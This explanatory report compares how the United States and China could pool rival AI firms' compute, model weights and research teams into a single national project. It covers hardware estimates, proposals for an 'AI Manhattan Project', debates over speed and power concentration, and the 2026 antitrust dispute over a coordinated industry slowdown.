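# Pooling rival firms' compute, model weights and teams into one national AI effort: the United States and China compared

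## What would be pooled, and who holds it

A few companies, known in the industry as frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Nearly all of them are American or Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI) lead in the United States. China's developers include Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the much smaller DeepSeek. These companies compete for customers, chips and staff, and each trains its own models. Pooling would mean combining the compute, model weights and teams of several companies in one country to train a single model.

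The speed of pooling matters because, if a military crisis broke out or an international agreement to limit training collapsed, each country would start with the strength of its best single developer. Chips at other firms would add to that strength only once they had been combined. A country with a large but divided stock might need a year to do this, while a country with a smaller stock might need two months. During the ten months between, the balance of usable strength could be quite different from the balance of chips. The stock would also grow during the merger. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. At that pace, the chips on hand at the start of a year-long merger would make up about a third of the stock at its end.

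### Compute, weights and people

Compute is processing capacity. Engineers count it in chips, in operations per second, or in the total operations in one training run, the continuous computation that produces a model from data. A frontier run needs a cluster of many thousands of AI chips wired together closely enough to work on the same calculation.

Chips differ in power, so analysts need a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch's researchers divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. Google's own AI chip, the seventh-generation TPU, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the unit measures only peak speed on paper, it counts a hundred thousand chips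 in one cluster the same as a hundred thousand spread over forty sites, which is a weakness when assessing pooling.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's code, they are enough to run it. Weights are files, so one firm can give another a copy and keep its own, which is impossible with a chip. Frontier developers use existing models to build new ones, although a training run can start from random numbers instead. They continue training an existing model, use it to write or grade training data, or train a new model on its outputs, a technique known as distillation.

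The research team chooses the data, the design and the size of the model, and works out why runs fail. Much of the knowledge needed for this comes from trial runs. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Berg and Ho (2025) write in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that large jumps in scale call for preparatory runs to find problems early, and that these have to happen in sequence. They suggest this is one reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer, and far more human effort, than expected.

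A firm can hold one of these assets without the others. Oracle owns the equivalent of about a million H100s, mostly to rent out, but has no frontier model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model without getting the training data, the failed experiments or the people who learned from them. OpenAI and Anthropic have leading models and teams but own very little of the hardware they use.

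### Shared access, joint run, full merger

Rival firms can pool these assets to different degrees. In a hypothetical example, one company, Alder, has 600,000 H100-equivalents, and another, Birch, has 400,000 and the better model. Each uses half its chips to serve customers, which leaves 300,000 for research and training at Alder and 200,000 at Birch.

Shared access is the loosest degree of pooling. The firms lend chips or models to a common effort but stay separate. For example, Alder might lend Birch 200,000 chips and put Birch in charge of the effort. Birch's research fleet would double to 400,000 chips, and Alder's would fall to 100,000. The two firms would not need to link their clusters, because Birch could move its experiments or its customers onto the borrowed chips and free its own cluster for the big training run. But if Birch's model runs in Alder's building, Birch has to trust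 Alder's security to protect its weights. When the loan ends, each company is in roughly the same position as before.

A joint run goes further, because the firms stay separate but train one model together on their combined compute. All 500,000 research chips work on that model. Alder and Birch must first agree on its design, its training data, the software stack (the layers of code between a model and a chip) and who gets the finished weights. They may also have different makes of chip. Each company keeps its older models, its customers and its payroll.

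In a full merger, compute, weights and staff come under one management. That management can drop duplicate experiments and build one team from the best people at both firms. It can also take chips away from customers, which looser arrangements leave each company to do voluntarily. In an emergency, the merged firm could put up to a million H100-equivalents on research and training, but it would have to shut down both firms' products to do so.

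In real companies too, the compute that serves customers is a large reserve. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At Anthropic, less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. An emergency order to stop serving the public would therefore free a larger share of compute at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

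Something close to shared access to compute already exists through an ordinary business deal. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of the newer Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. The deal served Anthropic's own growth rather than a common project, but it put one frontier developer's work on a direct rival's chips without a government order.

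### American owners and tenants

In the United States, the companies that own AI chips and the companies that train models on them only partly overlap. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google alone owned a quarter of it. Epoch's separate count of users covers the five developers that probably had the most compute available.

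| Company | Owns, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Share of world stock | Its frontier lab uses (million, with 90% interval) | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | about 25% | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | about 10% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | about 17% | no estimate | – |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | about 12% | no estimate | – |
| Meta | about 2.3 | roughly 10% | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | about 6% |
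| SpaceX/xAI | most of what it uses | about 3% | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | about 4% |
| OpenAI | very little | – | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | about 11% |
| Anthropic | very little | – | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | about 7% |

The ownership column gives shares of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. The use column covers only those already running, perhaps 16 million if installation takes three months. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and OpenAI's share of use rises from 11 percent to nearly 15 percent.

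Adding the chips companies own to the chips labs use would also count the same chips twice. Amazon and Google own most of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic uses, while Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, own most of OpenAI's. The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, well under half of what was running. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers and systems such as those that choose advertisements and posts on Instagram. A project that combined only the labs' current compute would therefore leave out most of the world's chips, many of them American-owned.

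Google comes closest to having the compute, model weights and teams in one company, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, does not control all of the compute. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with search, advertising and other internal work. Outsiders can only guess at the split, so the interval in the table is wide. Meta's lab is in a similar position.

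At least two companies have a say over whether a rented chip can be pooled. The tenant decides what runs on the chip during the contract but cannot freely sell it, move it or hand it to a third party. The owner cannot put it into a joint run without taking it from the tenant. Other parties may also have a say, because some data centres belong partly to developers or outside investors, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and others serve as collateral for loans. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic alone would therefore combine their weights and teams, but only the compute that their leases let them share.

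All these figures are a year old, and the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is close to $40 billion at an annual rate, compared with the roughly $50 billion OpenAI had planned for the whole of 2026. The Colossus 1 lease alone gave Anthropic extra compute equal to a quarter of what it had at the end of 2025, and took away about half of what SpaceX's lab had been using. SpaceX now seems to be as much a supplier of compute as an AI developer, and OpenAI's lead over Anthropic has probably narrowed since the table's date.

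### China's smaller and murkier stock

Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is about a million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI alone was using. If the figure is right, a perfect merger of every Chinese firm's own chips would have produced a fleet smaller than that of one American tenant. (Berg and Ho reckon that consolidation in the United States would multiply the compute behind the largest project four to five times.)

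The figure is probably too low. It leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. It also covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei products, although Alibaba and Baidu design AI chips too. Bogaart and colleagues report that in Epoch's later count, which follows chips to the country where they end up, China has about 10 percent of the compute delivered since 2022 and the United States has 72 percent. China's share is higher by number of chips, around 18 percent, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. The two shares differ because China relies on weaker chips.

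Another way to estimate the total is from the computing that China's AI services and training runs would require. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts this at a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents, including some 128,000 for a dedicated training cluster. If the whole fleet runs at 20 percent of capacity, because chips are in transit, in reserve or idle between runs, meeting the same demand would take 2.8 million. The low figure is less than SpaceX's lab used at the end of 2025, while the high one is more than any single American lab used at that date and a little over half of what Google owned. Because the estimates differ fivefold, nobody outside China can say with confidence how large a Chinese pool would be.

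Spending is unlikely to close the gap soon. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) projects that Chinese capital spending on AI will double in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), but estimates the scale of China's buildout at 15 to 20 percent of the American level.

The Chinese total is even harder to break down by company, because Epoch AI puts all Chinese buyers in one category. The best evidence on a single company concerns ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, and finds that the largest tenant leases a fifth of it. ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026) identifies that tenant as ByteDance and adds that outside operators own most of the capacity it uses. ByteDance's share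 of AI compute may differ from its share of power, because data centres also house ordinary servers. ByteDance may own many of the chips in the buildings it leases, which would put it in a stronger position than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu resemble Google more than OpenAI because they run clouds, train their own models and have large consumer businesses that also need chips. Huawei also makes the chips. Its Ascend line overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, which may overstate the chips' performance. Huawei's own sites are modest by American standards. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that the company's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

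DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that bought chips early for trading research. High-Flyer spent roughly $180 million on two data centres, and only four other Chinese companies had as many chips at the time, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Those early purchases are weak evidence of DeepSeek's share today. The state carriers (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) also own clusters, and they are the only holders on this list that the central government controls through ownership.

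Some of the best chips available to Chinese firms are outside the country. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) describes a plan for ByteDance to use about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, would acquire and operate in Malaysia. Beijing could order ByteDance to contribute its share of such a cluster, but it has no authority over the Malaysian site, and Washington has some authority over the chips. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American technology in November 2026. The commentator Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that Washington and the American labs moved that month to cut off China's supply of smuggled chips, chips rented just outside the country, and the outputs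 of American models. In a crisis, China could lose its rented compute before it had pooled it.

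## Proposals for a single American project

Proposals to combine American AI development under the government date from 2024. Most borrow the name of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, but their aims vary. Some proponents want to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, before China does. Others worry about spies or about who will own the profits. Few proposals specify how much of the companies' compute, model weights and staff they would combine.

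### Who has proposed what

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a detailed early forecast in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He thought the arrangement could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the military would not have to employ the researchers itself. Cloud companies, AI labs and the government would form a joint venture, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. This would be a full merger of frontier training, even if the parent companies kept selling other products. Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028, a period that has now begun with the labs still separate.

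In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its top recommendation. Berg and Ho quote the commission as recommending that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. That wording doesn't specify how much the labs would pool. Congress could follow it by funding one existing lab, building a new government lab, or pushing all the labs to combine.

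*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the government might own, fund and protect such an effort, is mainly concerned with security. It says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the American frontier labs. Someone who accepts this might favor a single project even if it trained models more slowly, because a lead matters little if China can copy the weights.

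Calls for public ownership multiplied in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the government should own half of each large AI company. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites news reports that Trump administration officials held early talks with companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about taking shares or a cut of the profits. Such stakes would not by themselves pool the companies' compute, model weights or teams, because each company would go on training its own model. If the government owned half of every large lab, however, it could use its position as a shareholder to press for a merger.

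Some writers also advocate full nationalization. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that the state take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, sets no such condition and compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has mused that AGI might be better as a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. If the government took over OpenAI and Anthropic and ran them as one lab, it would fully merge their weights and teams, but not the chips they rent.

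Congress has not settled on any of these proposals. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia put forward a package of AI bills in July 2026, and Senator Warner's office (2026) lists "promoting competition and safety" among its four priorities. That aim is hard to reconcile with combining rival firms into a single lab.

### How large a national project could be

Berg and Ho estimated the size of such a project in July 2025. They imagined a government-initiated project that would consolidate private compute and spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak, which would be about $122 billion a year in today's economy. NASA cost about 0.8 percent at the peak of Apollo, or $244 billion.

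Berg and Ho then convert the larger sum into operations. An H100 delivers about 22 billion operations per second per dollar of its price, at 16-bit precision. They assume three years of spending at the Apollo level, with a fifth going to things other than hardware, and chips that improve by 30 percent a year in operations per dollar. They also assume a 100-day training run that uses the chips at 40 percent of their peak speed and does its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which doubles the rate. The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

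As a check, Berg and Ho also extended the trend in Nvidia's sales, without reference to GDP. On that trend, American buyers would spend an average of $230 billion a year on AI hardware and end up with the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Berg and Ho settle on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, around 500 times the largest training run when they wrote and 10,000 times GPT-4's. They estimate that the project would reach this scale about two years early.

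The obvious objection was the power a single site would need, which Berg and Ho put at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants above 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. But energy companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to move the project's orders to the front of the queue. The 7.4-gigawatt estimate may be too low, because it rests partly on the assumption that chips run at 40 percent utilization, and a chip waiting for data still draws much of its full power.

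The budget looked enormous in 2025, but private companies have since passed it. Rhodium Group's comparison of the Chinese and American buildouts implies American spending of very roughly $700 billion to $930 billion in 2026, or between 2 and 3 percent of GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic are spending on compute at a combined rate of around $90 billion a year, about three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's peak by Berg and Ho's measure.

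The chip count is probably also ahead of Berg and Ho's timeline. If the United States has 72 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and the stock has kept growing at anything like its recent pace, the country passed 27 million in the second half of 2026, more than a year before their date. Those chips are spread over many owners and uses, so nobody can train a model on all of them.

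An Apollo-sized budget would now add only a quarter to a third to what companies already spend, so the argument that a national project would speed up progress depends almost entirely on consolidation. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone, by increasing compute four- to fivefold, would bring progress forward by about a year.

### What pooling is worth in months

The value of consolidation depends on how much of the country's compute the largest developer already has. If it has a quarter, a project with all the compute would have at most four times as much. Different makes of chip, distant sites and disorganization would waste some of the total, and if half were wasted, the project would have only twice as much usable compute as the largest developer. If two equal labs merged and wasted half their combined compute, they would have no more than each had alone. In general, the multiple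 equals the fraction of the pooled compute that remains usable, divided by the largest developer's share.

A quarter is a reasonable estimate of a leading lab's share of compute in the United States. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 28 percent of the five biggest American labs' combined compute, so pooling all of it would give a project at most about 3.5 times what OpenAI had. That limit rises if the project can also take chips from cloud customers and advertising systems. But Google could do some of that alone, because it owned roughly three times the compute its lab was using and on paper could triple the lab's share without a merger.

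A multiple of compute is easier to judge as time. A developer whose compute grows by a factor *g* each year will reach *G* times its present size after *t* years, where *gᵗ = G*. Taking natural logarithms gives:

months gained = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth)

The result is sensitive to the growth rate, and there are at least three candidates. The newest comes from Epoch AI, which found in 2026 that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months. If that trend continues, the total stock will eventually grow at the same pace, about 2.5-fold a year. The second candidate is threefold, roughly the growth of the total stock in 2025. The third is fourfold, the annual rate that Berg and Ho's piece used for the largest training runs and the rate at which Anthropic's spending on compute is growing now.

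| Gain in compute | Growth of 2.5× a year | 3× a year | 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (leader has a quarter, nothing lost) | 18 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 2 (leader has a quarter, half lost) | 9 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 1.7 (OpenAI and Anthropic only, nothing lost) | 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |

Pooling helps only if setting it up delays research by less than the time it gains. That delay may be shorter than the merger itself. If pooling doubles the leader's usable compute, worth nine months of progress, and the reorganization sets the research teams back by six, the country comes out three months ahead. If the teams lose a year instead, the country ends up three months behind where it would have been had it left the companies alone. Aschenbrenner, who favors the project, wants the government to begin a couple of years early to have time to tighten security, prepare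 officials and build "a functioning merged lab". Losing even half of that time from research would cancel most of the gain in the top row of the table.

Government delay also reduces the gain from pooling if the leading developer's compute grows faster than everyone else's. Suppose a lab has a quarter of national compute, and over a year its compute grows fourfold while the national total grows 2.5-fold. Its share rises to 40 percent, so pooling could multiply its compute by at most 2.5, down from four a year earlier.

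Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan might leave Nvidia unable to supply a national project. If compute then grew only 1.5-fold a year, doubling the leader's usable compute would equal 21 months of growth rather than nine, and quadrupling it would equal 41. With few new chips to buy, pooling would be one of the only ways left to add compute. On these figures, the case for merging the labs is fairly weak during the present boom but much stronger if the chip supply collapses.

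### Would one project be faster?

All of this assumes that, apart from the technical losses, a merged project would use compute about as well as the leading lab does. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought doubt this in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They accept that pooling compute would speed up development, but they weigh that against the extra bureaucracy of a large government project, the ideas lost with fewer competitors, and the steps China might take in response. They do not claim to know whether the gain would outweigh these effects.

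Some readers thought this far too favorable to centralization. In comments on the forum LessWrong under Davidson and Hadshar's paper, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one critic wrote that a single project would "massively slow down" progress. The critic gave nuclear fusion as an example. In the 1960s many groups tried many designs and learned quickly. Then one faction argued that the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor, would work if built large enough, and that faction won most of the government funding for about half a century. Progress became very slow, and the critic suspects that better designs went undiscovered.

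Another commenter replied that fusion was too hard in the 1960s and that today's startups depend on better magnets, materials and electronics, so centralization may have followed from the difficulty instead of causing it. A third pointed out that about half of the new fusion companies use designs other than the tokamak, some of them dating from the 1960s, and that researchers could have tried ceramic superconductors in the 1990s but did not. That point is fair, but it doesn't settle the matter. Concentrating on one method is less risky in AI, because developers already have one that has improved with scale for years, while fusion scientists had no working reactor to scale up.

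The Manhattan Project, the other side's favorite example, is no better as evidence. The same critic noted that almost nobody in the West was working on a bomb beforehand, so the project shows the effect of starting work rather than of merging it. This is a slight overstatement, because British scientists had a serious program. But American AI companies are already spending several times the share of GDP that Apollo did, and a government that merged them would be reorganizing an industry already working at full capacity. The bomb project also started slowly. Aschenbrenner recounts that Einstein's letter reached President Roosevelt in 1939, that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and that the full effort began only in December 1941.

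Management may matter more than any of these analogies. The speed of an AI lab depends on thousands of small choices about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix a failing training run. With five labs, the country benefits from whichever turns out to be best run, and nobody has to pick it in advance. A single project depends on the managers the government appoints. Its supporters can answer that the government could put the current leading lab in charge and give it the others' chips. That works well at first, but no rival could then overtake the leader if it later made a bad bet.

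The project could keep rival teams within it, a possibility Davidson and Hadshar raise in discussing races between labs. It would then have to divide its chips among them, losing part of the gain that justified the merger.

Thierer makes a broader version of the objection. He describes markets as a process of discovery in which companies try competing ideas and customers decide which ones survive. Under public ownership, officials would choose which firms to support, which technical solutions to develop and which uses to allow. He cites the commercial success of American computing and internet services, which is good evidence about products with many possible uses but less direct evidence about a crash effort to train one model.

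Much of the disagreement is over whether AI is more like a single weapon or a general-purpose input. Lawfare contrasts the Manhattan Project, a secret effort with one product, with Apollo, a public program whose guidance and propulsion technology found both civilian and military uses. It argues that the United States needs to lead in many uses of AI at once. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* adds that if AI feeds into thousands of different products, a government can protect its military applications without controlling the whole industry. Pooling would be most useful if one very capable model decided the outcome and having it a few months earlier mattered more than a healthy market.

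Even if a single American project ran faster, it might not widen the lead over China, because China would respond. Davidson and Hadshar expect that an American merger might prompt China to merge its own developers, perhaps more quickly, or to blockade Taiwan. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his co-authors argue that rivals would sabotage any bid for sole dominance, creating a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (Fortune, 2025). A single project at one site would be an obvious target.

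The risk of theft, however, is an argument for a single project. One commenter on the LessWrong version illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. If spies had a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights of a single national project, and dividing their efforts among three separate labs reduced the chance at each to 33 percent, their chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.67³, or 70 percent. Davidson and Hadshar replied that the government could probably give strong protection to between two and five projects, and that a national project might hire so many more people that it gave spies more ways in. The calculation assumes that the labs are equally advanced. If one is well ahead, its security matters far more than the others'.

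Davidson and Hadshar tentatively oppose a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power, and they treat speed as secondary. Rebecca Gibbons has the same worry about the companies as they are now. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), she compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of Altman or Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who can each decide to release a model that others might use to harm millions. Merging the labs would replace several such people with one, and whether that is an improvement depends on who oversees that person.

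Some designs fall between one lab and five. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a central project that carries out only safety testing and pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It would have to share its models with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. This is close to a joint run, since one large training run serves all the firms while they keep their own products and customers. In a later exchange, one of the two wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six. If the leading firm began with a quarter of American compute and the total were split into two equal pools, each pool would have at most twice that firm's compute. That is worth six to nine months before any losses, and each pool would still have one competitor to learn from.

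### What American firms already share

The closest thing to an official American project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. Under it, the Department of Energy is combining its national laboratories' resources with technology from private companies to speed up scientific research. According to China-US Focus, the government describes it as the largest consolidation of federal scientific resources since the Apollo program. The consolidation covers resources the government already has and does not include the companies' own fleets of chips.

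In October 2026 companies pledged $2.4 billion of tools and credits to the Genesis Mission and its consortium. This is the mildest form of shared access. A credit lets a scientist use a company's computers or models up to a certain value, while the company keeps the chips and the weights. The sum is small for the industry, since Anthropic spends as much on compute in about three weeks. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post argued that the government is a "mere tenant" in the Genesis Mission, whereas in the Manhattan Project it seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents.

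Companies have moved far more compute between themselves by renting it. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 added about a quarter to its compute, which was equal to two to three months of ordinary growth by the formula for months gained. The lease required no new law or change of management.

These deals slightly weaken the case for a national project, because they already move chips from companies with less use for them to companies with more. But such deals are limited, because SpaceX's own lab lost the use of the chips Anthropic rented, and a lab that wanted to keep competing would not rent out much more.

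Such a lease does not oblige either company to share weights, training data or the results of failed experiments. SpaceX and Anthropic keep their own research teams, and each can spend months on an approach that the other has already found does not work. A joint training run would require them to exchange much of what they now keep secret, and rivals that coordinate that closely risk breaking antitrust law.

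## The 2026 request for an antitrust exemption

In 2026 the leading American labs wanted to slow AI development together, but found it hard to coordinate without risking an antitrust case. A national project would combine the labs to speed up development. Its legal defenses would differ, but it would face the same regulators, courts and suspicious competitors.

### From a conditional pause to a White House accord

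In June the Anthropic Institute published an essay about AI systems that could design and build their own successors. In it, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause its frontier work if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that the company's lawyers might have good reason to advise against such a deal.

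A lab that paused alone would accomplish little, because a less cautious one could take the lead. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling for every lab to stop training for six months, but no lab paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow. The labs therefore needed an agreement, and agreements among competitors are a central concern of antitrust law.

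Some senators were already seeking an exemption. On July 13, Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted an amendment to the annual defense bill that would exempt certain AI safety cooperation from antitrust law. They also introduced a separate bill on the subject that month. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year.

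On September 12 Dario Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed the same day. Amodei wrote that the government did not have to join the labs' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, disclosed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks.

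The companies disagreed about whether they needed permission. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption, and Lehane did not expect to need one. Lehane reasoned that airlines already share sensitive information about safety and that the Obama administration had told companies they could share information about cyberattacks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much broader request than Amodei's waiver, in which AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

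The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the leading AI companies wanted to keep newcomers out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had said on September 15 that he is alarmed when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that the two together would protect incumbents from challenge. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Attorney General Todd Blanche would not prejudge the matter. Another senior American official wanted to hear more about the proposed collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

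On September 18, four subscribers to the labs' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They argued that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to the companies slowing down together, but not to a company doing so on its own. As evidence, they cite supportive replies posted on social media on September 12 and a statement that senior lab employees signed in July. The court must decide whether the replies amount to an agreement.

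On September 29, President Trump brought the leaders of Nvidia, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, and the president of OpenAI, to the White House, where they signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories endorsed internal controls on their models, a dedicated team to run those controls, outside auditors and independent board committees. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that company representatives will meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves each company responsible for its own technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead and self-policing, with a vague reference to future laws. The labs had asked for legal room to slow down, but they got neither an antitrust exemption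 nor an agreement to slow down.

The president's approval does not protect the companies in court. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and they later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that the officials' knowledge and approval did not give the companies immunity, because Congress had set a formal procedure for granting it and the companies had not used it. AI labs that pooled their chips at a president's informal invitation would have the same problem.

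In October Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the exemption request as a ruse. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts on safety cooperation. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful.

### What the Sherman and Clayton Acts prohibit

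Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show first that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also has competitive benefits, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can respond that a less harmful agreement could have achieved the same benefits.

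A coordinated pause risks being illegal per se because it is an agreement among rivals to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead points out that a pause works only if the labs commit to it, notify and check on one another, and punish anyone who cheats, but that written terms of this kind are also excellent evidence of an illegal agreement. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a lab whose model fails a safety test pauses, and the others pause work on similar models. Felstead thinks this scheme would be easier to defend if each lab signed a separate contract with a common auditor, although one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.

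The rule of reason does not guarantee success, because courts may refuse to count benefits unrelated to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it had to forbid its members to bid against one another on price because cheap engineering endangered the public. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce expert thinks the ruling may also prevent agencies from trading off competition against AI safety.

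Labs that pooled their compute to beat China would face the same problem. A judge could agree that the country needed the model and still hold that national security is not a competitive benefit. The labs would have a better argument if they could say that together they would build a model none of them could build alone, or build one sooner, and that customers would benefit.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers and acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, so the government can act before the harm happens. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Justice Department and the FTC and then wait, usually 30 days. If either agency has doubts, it can demand more documents, and a serious investigation commonly takes about a year.

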